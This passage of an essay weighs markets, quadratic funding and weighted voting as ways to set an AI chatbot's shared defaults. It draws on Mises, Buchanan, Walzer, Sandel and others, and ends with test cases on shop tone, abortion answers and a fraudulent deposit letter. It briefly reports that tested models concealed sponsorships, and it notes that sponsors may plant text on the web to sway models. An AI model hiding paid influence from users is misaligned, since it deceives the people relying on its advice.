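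Quadratic funding could pay for bounties that companies have little reason to offer. If 200 people in debt each gave $2 towards a bounty for conversations in which a chatbot recommends a payday lender, the formula would turn their $400 into $80,000, or a proportionate share if the matching pool were too small. A lender that gave $400 to a different bounty would get no match. But it could give $2 to each of 200 employees to donate, and an identity check wouldn't catch this because the donors would all be real people.

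### When the purchases conflict

Wieliczka can plant a meadow in one village and build a playground in another, and a model can similarly learn both coding and Hindi. But a model can't have two opposite defaults for the same question.

Suppose the six people in the earlier example want labels that favour direct medical answers, and the other four want labels that favour cautious ones. Every dollar buys ten labels, all on the same kind of comparison. Equal Shares again spends $60 on the majority's batches and $40 on the minority's, so the reward model is trained on 600 labels for direct answers and 400 for cautious ones. The model then scores direct answers about 0.4 points higher, which corresponds to a 60 percent chance that an annotator prefers them.

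The effect of the minority's $40 depends on the rest of the training. If the developer pushes the main model hard towards the highest score, the model will nearly always answer directly, and the minority's spending will have almost no effect. If the developer stops earlier, the model may answer cautiously about 40 percent of the time, much as it would under random dictatorship.

Either way, most of the money is wasted. If both sides had spent half as much, direct answers would still have led, by 300 labels to 200, and the scores would have been about the same. Both sides together would have had $50 left for coding or Hindi. But neither side can safely cut back alone. If only the majority cut its spending to $30, cautious answers would win by 400 labels to 300.

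The proofs behind these schemes exclude such cases. Peters and colleagues assume that a voter values several projects at the sum of their separate values, and Buterin and colleagues assume that projects do not interact. Here, the value of a direct batch depends on how many cautious batches other people buy. The ballots in Wieliczka and Aarau also recorded only support, so voters could oppose a project that would harm them only by funding something else.

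Quadratic funding can increase the waste, because the sponsor pays for both sides. If 100 people give $1 for direct answers and 100 give $1 for cautious ones, each side receives $10,000, and the two sets of labels cancel out. The sponsor could avoid this by adding up the square roots of each side's donations, subtracting one total from the other, and squaring the difference. Neither side would then get anything in this example. If 120 people gave $1 for direct answers and 100 for cautious ones, the direct side would get 20², or $400, and the cautious side nothing. This saves a lot of money, but it amounts to a quadratic vote on the default, and the minority no longer gets a share.

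Some conflicts disappear if the model can tell situations apart. Labels could teach it to draw on faith when a grieving user mentions her church and to give a secular reply when a grieving user doesn't, and both groups would get the behavior they spent their budget on. This doesn't help when two situations look the same to the model, as with the self-described nurse who asks about overdoses.

Bounties conflict less than labels do. One group could pay for examples of reckless medical advice and another for examples of needless refusals, and the developer would learn about both faults. The groups would conflict only when the developer decides how to retrain the model.

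Porto Alegre had a similar difficulty with large projects. Abers and colleagues found that its process worked best for small local works that neighbours could more or less agree on. When the city wanted a major road across several regions, participants insisted on outside funding so that the road wouldn't compete with their own projects. A developer could likewise reserve its labelling budget for additions that most people would welcome or at least not mind, such as better Hindi or support for screen readers.

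The developer may not know in advance which batches conflict, though. Lawyers who reward thorough answers and blind users who reward short ones could unintentionally undo each other's work. The developer could check by training small models on each batch separately and on both together. If one group's improvement vanished in the combined model, the developer could warn both groups before they spent their money.

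## When is it fair for money to decide?

Equal credits and equal budgets are both meant to correct the influence of wealth. Some free-market economists see much less need for correction, because they regard spending as a kind of voting and think it serves people better than elections do.

### Every penny a ballot

In 1905 the American economist Frank Fetter called the market "a democracy where every penny gives a right of vote", as Mises Wire's *The Market is True Democracy* recounts. Someone who spends a dollar on a book instead of ten dishes of ice cream gives printers more work. Fetter also described two ways to find out who is a good orator. A panel of judges can award a prize, or the speaker can charge fifty cents admission and see who comes. The judges decide what others deserve, while ticket buyers decide only what they themselves will pay. In these terms, the staff who write a model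 specification and a thousand survey participants are all judges, while a customer who picks one chatbot over another is a ticket buyer.

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises developed the idea in *Human Action* (1949). He argued that consumers direct production, because a business that ignores them loses money and eventually closes. This is usually called consumers' sovereignty, a term W. H. Hutt popularised in the 1930s, according to Econlib's *Profits are social authentication*. Mises thought markets improve on elections, because votes for the losing side have no direct effect on policy, but "on the market no vote is cast in vain". For example, publishers print detective stories for the majority and poetry for the few, and bakeries make bread for people on special diets.

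Mises conceded that the rich cast more votes in the market, but replied that they had won their wealth through earlier votes, by serving consumers well. This is the weakest part of his case. People also get rich through inheritance and luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013), even Friedrich Hayek and Frank Knight, who defended free markets, denied that market incomes reflect moral merit. And making a fortune from good tyres doesn't show any special insight into how a chatbot should discuss religion.

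### Six differences between buying and voting

The American economist James Buchanan (1954) made a more careful comparison. In *Vote et marché*, a French translation of his article, he finds six differences between buying and voting, and complains that the slogan "one dollar, one vote" draws attention only to unequal power. The last column below applies his list to AI.

| | Buying | Voting | Subscribing to a chatbot |
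|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Buyers get what they choose | Voters can't know which option will win | Subscribers get the model, but the developer may change it |
| Participation | Buyers take society's choices as given | Voters know they are choosing for a group | Subscribers rarely think about other users |
| Responsibility | Each buyer bears a clear cost | Voters share responsibility and can abstain | Subscribers pay, but outsiders may bear some of the harm |
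| Options | A little more of one thing, a little less of another | Usually all or nothing | One package, partly adjustable |
| Coercion | Nobody has to accept what others chose | Losers have to accept the result | People who dislike a fixed default have to accept it or leave |
| Power | Unequal | Ideally equal | Unequal |

People may want different things as voters than as shoppers, because voters choose for a group. Buchanan's example is a businessman who puts up a billboard to advertise his products but would vote to ban all billboards. His choices are consistent because a billboard helps him while others have them, but he may still prefer a town without any.

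Buchanan thought that markets give individuals more freedom and make them choose more rationally, while voting may bring out more concern for the general interest. He also separated the method of choosing from the distribution of power. If a market's only fault is that some people have too little money, society can redistribute the money and keep the market. But he held that people must first vote on how much to redistribute and which matters to leave to the market.

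### Do the premises hold for AI?

The case for letting money decide a model's defaults has four premises: buyers bear the consequences of their choices, they pay for what serves them, they can switch to a competitor if dissatisfied, and their payments fund the product.

Buyers bear many of the consequences of their choices. If a bakery chooses a model that is rude to customers, the bakery loses business. Buchanan suspected that voters are less careful, and sometimes support a public project only because they haven't thought about what it costs. A panel could likewise vote for longer answers without considering the cost. At $5 per million output tokens, adding 200 tokens to each of a million answers would cost a business $1,000, and the panel would pay none of it. But a buyer's choice can also harm others, such as a flour supplier who receives a misleading letter written by the bakery's model.

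People's wishes are harder to infer from their payments. A shopper can buy slightly more cheese and slightly less bread, and the shop learns something from each purchase. Buchanan pointed out that markets would lose this flexibility if everyone had to spend all their money on a single product. A chatbot subscription is a bit like that, because its defaults come bundled. If ten defaults are in dispute and each has two settings, there are 1,024 combinations but only a handful of leading chatbots to choose from. Someone who renews may like nine of the settings and hate the tenth. Users can change some defaults with an instruction, but only if they notice them. The models that Wu and colleagues tested often concealed sponsorships, so a customer who bought a sponsored ticket revealed very little about what served her.

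Markets may also change what people want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the criticism that markets push people towards wants that are profitable to satisfy but that they might not choose on reflection. If users come to like flattery because their chatbot flatters them, their subscription renewals are poor evidence that flattery is good for them.

Mises himself made an exception for monopoly prices, which he said infringe the rule of consumers, and Buchanan left imperfect competition out of his analysis. AI is not a monopoly, since several developers compete. A company with engineers can also run an open model on its own machines, so large businesses can leave fairly easily. Ordinary users who want something unusual are in a worse position. Buchanan acknowledged that a buyer's dollar can have no effect when a product needs many customers and too few want it. GPT-4o's last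 users, for example, were a tiny share of ChatGPT's, but there could still have been hundreds of thousands of them. A bakery can stay open with far fewer customers, but no other company could sell GPT-4o to those users.

Leaving also helps only if the alternatives differ. Zhang and colleagues found a secular tilt across leading models, so an English-speaking user who wanted more traditional answers by default could have tried them all without finding one that gave such answers.

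Revenue pays for the product and gives developers a reason to find out what people need. But needing customers doesn't justify giving the biggest spenders more say over the defaults everyone shares, just as a restaurant's need for diners doesn't entitle the one who orders the most to choose everyone else's dinner. A developer can sell its services without selling influence over its shared defaults, which is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic promise about advertising.

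All four premises therefore apply much better to a bakery adjusting its own assistant than to a default that reaches millions of people who had no part in the purchase.

### What money should not buy

The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in his 1983 book *Spheres of Justice* that every society blocks some exchanges. According to *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), a blogger's summary of his chapter on money, these include the sale of people, votes, officials' decisions, criminal justice, exemptions from jury duty, prizes, and love. Walzer thought that someone who builds a better mousetrap or opens a restaurant deserves the profits, and that shopkeepers who pander to our desires do no harm as long as they aren't selling votes or political influence. He objected to money earned in the market buying power elsewhere. On this view, a hotel chain may pay for a cheerful booking assistant,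 but a political party may not pay to decide how ChatGPT describes its opponents.

A defender of markets could reply that people already pay to spread political opinions through newspapers, books and campaign advertisements, and that most societies rightly allow it. This is a fair argument against banning opinionated chatbots. It is less convincing as a defense of hidden influence over a general-purpose chatbot, because readers usually know which way a newspaper leans and can buy another. A better reply is that bans can drive a trade underground, a risk the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions for markets in general. If developers refuse to sell influence, sponsors may plant text on the web instead. Mises blamed business bribery on governments that have privileges to hand out. The equivalent remedy for AI would be to let users choose more settings themselves, which would make the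 defaults less valuable to buyers.

Sandel (1998), in *What Money Can't Buy*, separates two objections to markets that people often confuse. The coercion objection is that desperate people don't really choose freely, as when a peasant sells a kidney to feed his family. It disappears if nobody is desperate. The corruption objection is that buying and selling can degrade a good, and this objection would apply even if everyone were equally rich. One of his examples is close to sponsored AI. Bookshops used to fill their windows with books that someone in the shop thought worth reading, but by the 1990s publishers were paying American chains tens of thousands of dollars for the space. Sandel asks why this isn't a bribe, since we would call it one if an author paid a shop owner to give her book a better spot.

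In Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, the philosopher Debra Satz replies to Sandel that a religious person can buy a Bible without thinking that the price expresses its worth. She sees it as a great virtue of markets that people can trade a good even when they disagree about its meaning, and she suggests that fairness may matter more than corruption. Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski add that what a sale symbolises depends on culture, so symbolism alone can't show that the sale is wrong.

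These replies don't fully answer the bookshop case, but the remaining objection is mainly about deception, since customers take the window display for a recommendation. A sign saying "publishers paid for this display" would remove most of the harm. A label would be less effective on a chatbot's answer, because the user asked for advice and still wouldn't have received any.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues more broadly in *The Ethical Limitations of the Market* (1990) that people value things in several different ways, so a society committed to freedom should limit markets more than liberals had thought. Some institutions, such as schools, should settle disagreements through "voice", where people argue about what to do, instead of "exit", where unhappy people take their money elsewhere. A chatbot that all of a country's schools use would be a natural candidate for voice. Defenders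 of markets can reply that complaints carry more weight when people can leave. Complaints about losing GPT-4o did carry weight in 2025, but OpenAI restored the model only for subscribers, so the option to leave gave influence to the people who were paying.

#### An equal say over shared rules

Andrei Marmor argues in *Authority, Equality and Democracy* that political authority is legitimate only if it is fair, and that fairness requires distributing political power equally. If a model's defaults are rules that everybody lives under, selling them is unfair even when the buyer chooses well.

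Defenders of markets can reply that a model's default is not like a law, because nobody is punished for ignoring ChatGPT. They can add that a company owns its model, and that forcing it to obey a public vote would limit its freedom and that of customers who like the product as it is. This reply is weaker when the model is harder to avoid. It works for someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays, but not so well for a job applicant whose letter a model reads, or a pupil whose school has picked one chatbot for everybody.

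#### Harm to people outside the deal

Economists accept that markets can fail when a deal harms someone who isn't part of it. Ronald Coase showed that the two sides could in theory solve this by bargaining. A factory's neighbours could pay it to pollute less, or it could pay them to put up with the smoke, depending on who has the legal right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such bargains are often too difficult and costly when many people are involved. People harmed by a chatbot's answer may not know that a chatbot was involved. Making developers pay for damage afterwards would help where somebody can trace the harm, but not with small harms to millions of people.

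### Is an equal voice any fairer?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against comparing a real market with an ideal bureaucracy. The same warning applies to comparing a real market with an ideal vote, since real votes have serious faults.

An equal vote can let people who barely care overrule those who care a great deal. *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter by Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, gives the hypothetical example of a national referendum on barring Southern Democrats from free radio time. The referendum might pass, but Congress would never pass such a measure, because the threatened minority's representatives would trade their votes on other matters for help blocking it. People who answer a developer's survey separately can't trade votes this way.

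Some minorities also lose again and again. If the same 60 percent of people outvote the same 40 percent on ten defaults, the minority gets none of the defaults it wanted, even though every vote counted equally. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that majority rule conflicts with political equality in such cases, because it ignores the power that people gain by belonging to a large group.

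#### Votes in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. They see equal votes as the special case in which stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a general election. They define a person's stake by how much the decision affects how well their life goes, not by sums of money, and strong feelings alone do not give someone a stake.

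Suppose three people vote on three changes to a chatbot. Ines is blind, Omar is still learning the language, and Ruth has dangerous allergies. Each change helps one of them a lot and slightly annoys the other two. The numbers are invented, but the pattern of votes comes from *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020).

| Change | Ines | Omar | Ruth | Equal votes | Votes weighted by stakes |
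|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid tables | +5 | −1 | −1 | Fails, 1 to 2 | Passes, 5 to 2 |
| Use simple words | −1 | +5 | −1 | Fails, 1 to 2 | Passes, 5 to 2 |
| Ask about allergies before suggesting food | −1 | −1 | +5 | Fails, 1 to 2 | Passes, 5 to 2 |
| All three together | +3 | +3 | +3 | | |

With equal votes, every change fails, although all three people would be better off if every change passed. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that the right weights always prevent this. For a choice between options x and y, they give person i this many votes:

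votes = |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

Here Iᵢ(x) measures how well x serves person i's interests. If f leaves the numbers unchanged and everyone votes for the option that serves them better, the option with the larger total benefit wins. If f flattens out, it gives priority to people who are worse off. With a square root, for example, moving from 1 to 4 counts as much as moving from 16 to 25.

Voting still adds information even if the developer already knows so much, because the weights measure only how much people have at stake, not which option they want. A developer may know that formatting matters a lot to blind users without knowing which format they prefer.

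All three changes would also have passed under quadratic voting with equal credits, since each person could have spent most of her credits on one change. The results differ when one person has more at stake overall. Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. Angell and Huseby object that people who are affected by more decisions, or affected more deeply, should have more power in total. They also answer the worry that rich people would get more votes because they own more. A small group of poor people who may lose a place their way of life depends on can have a stronger interest than a billionaire who may lose more money on one of many investments.

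Proportionality seems right in principle, but someone has to decide how much each person has at stake, and a developer that set the weights could steer the result without changing any votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer their principle as a guideline, not an exact formula. Even careful weights can leave a member of a small panel with no influence. If three people have two votes each and a fourth has one, the fourth can never change the outcome, because any two of the others already form a majority.

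#### What voters know

Buchanan assumed that buyers and voters are equally well informed, but he thought that buyers in fact know more, partly because they choose more continuously. A person who uses a chatbot every day will learn a lot about its tone but much less about its effects on other people, which a panel would have to judge.

One remedy is to give experts extra votes, as John Stuart Mill proposed for educated people. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject this because knowing more doesn't give anyone a right to represent other people's interests. Experts should influence decisions by persuading voters, which works much better in a citizens' assembly with time to hear evidence than in a quick survey.

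#### Who gets a vote?

A developer could consult its users, the citizens of a country or everyone its model affects. Users are the easiest to reach, but a landlord may use a chatbot to reject a tenant who has never used one. A vote of American citizens would include that tenant if she were American, but it would leave out users from other countries.

The widest answer is the all-affected principle, under which people should have a say in a decision if and only if it affects their interests. Angell and Huseby note that its supporters still have to specify whether the effect must be actual, probable or possible. If possible effects count, nearly everyone alive should have a say in decisions about a chatbot with a billion users. Bachmann and colleagues also count all affected people as stakeholders, and suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could speak for a public that lacks technical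 knowledge. This is practical, but the advocacy groups may be unelected.

Some affected people can't vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have suitable trustees vote on behalf of people who can't judge their own interests. They don't think parents should get extra votes on the main political questions, because parents are no better able than other voters to judge children's long-term political interests. A company that asked only adult users how a chatbot should treat teenagers would still need someone to represent the teenagers.

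### Does the developer remain responsible?

Customer demand or a public vote gives a developer only a weak excuse for a bad default, because the developer trained the model, knows its faults better than any customer or voter, and could have refused. Walzer's shopkeeper is likewise no longer harmless if the cars he sells are deadly, however many people want to buy them. Voting can make the problem worse because, as Buchanan observed, it divides responsibility among so many people that each may feel very little of it.

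Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should not train AI systems to satisfy a sum of people's preferences, because doing so may be morally unacceptable even if the sum is correct. They propose that each system follow standards that suit its role, much as we expect different things from a doctor and a shop assistant. Everyone with a relevant interest would negotiate these standards.

A developer could use "responsibility" as an excuse to get its way. If it can overrule any vote it considers irresponsible, it has not given up much power. It would help if the developer stated its grounds for overruling votes in advance and published its reason each time. OpenAI gave a reason for rejecting its participants' view on tailored political content, but it also decided whether that reason was good enough.

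### Three test cases

#### The tone of a shop's support assistant

If a garden centre wants its assistant to be chatty and to end every message with a pun, money should decide. The shop pays for the assistant, and it loses business if customers hate the assistant and go to another garden centre. The shop next door can have a brisk one. A national vote on tone would impose a single style on every shop, and most voters would have nothing at stake.

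The answer changes if the tone becomes a way to exploit people. Suppose a gym tells its assistant to sound hurt and keep asking questions whenever a member tries to cancel. The member can't just go elsewhere, because the assistant is trying to stop them from leaving. Walzer tolerated pandering but thought customers need protection against fraud, and a developer could reasonably refuse to support this kind of pressure even when it involves no lie. An electricity monopoly or a benefits office also has less claim than a garden centre to choose its own tone, because the people who write to it have nowhere else to go.

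#### The default answer on abortion

Suppose an advocacy group offers a developer $10 million to make its chatbot favor one side when users ask whether abortion is wrong. This is close to selling political influence, which is on Walzer's list, and users would have no way of noticing it. The group can still buy advertisements or run its own chatbot. A Catholic charity and an abortion rights group could each instruct an assistant to present its views, as long as visitors know whose assistant it is.

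But an equal vote on the answer would be little better. If 60 percent of voters supported one side, the chatbot would promote their view to the other 40 percent, and the result could change depending on which countries took part. Giving more weight to the votes of people with more at stake doesn't help either, because nobody can set the weights without first taking a side. Supporters of abortion rights will say that pregnant women have the most at stake, while opponents will say that the fetus does and that it needs a trustee to represent it.

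People who disagree about abortion may still agree on how a chatbot should handle the question. They might, for instance, want it to set out the main arguments on each side and let the user decide. Anthropic's public constitution emphasizes objectivity, which suggests that such agreement is possible. An equal vote on how the chatbot responds therefore seems much more defensible than a vote on which side it should take. Some people on both sides will object that balance is already a concession, because they see abortion as murder or as a basic right. If a user asks how late in pregnancy abortion is legal where she lives, the developer should ensure that the answer is accurate, whatever a sponsor or a majority would like her to hear.

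#### Helping a client deceive someone else

A letting agent pays for a model and asks it to write a letter falsely telling a departing tenant that her $1,000 deposit is not refundable. If she believes it, the agent gains $1,000 at her expense and the model's developer earns a few cents. The agent's payment reflects only the agent's interests. The kind of bargaining Coase described couldn't fix this even in theory, because a tenant who knew enough to bargain would no longer be deceived.

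A vote would probably protect the tenant, since more people rent homes than let them for a living. But the tenant shouldn't have to depend on being in the majority. A majority might not mind a letter aimed at an unpopular minority, but it would be just as fraudulent. The developer should refuse regardless of who pays or how people vote. That would hardly be imposing an eccentric value of its own, since even strong defenders of free markets generally want laws against fraud.

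Other requests are less clear. A company may want fake phishing emails to test its staff, and someone selling a used car may want help hinting that there is another buyer when there isn't. Most people would accept the test, since it protects the staff it fools, but they would probably disagree with each other about the seller's bluff. Voting can show preferences that are missing from sales figures. A seller may pay for an assistant that bluffs while other sellers have one, and still vote to ban bluffing by all assistants, for the same reason that Buchanan's businessman would vote against billboards.
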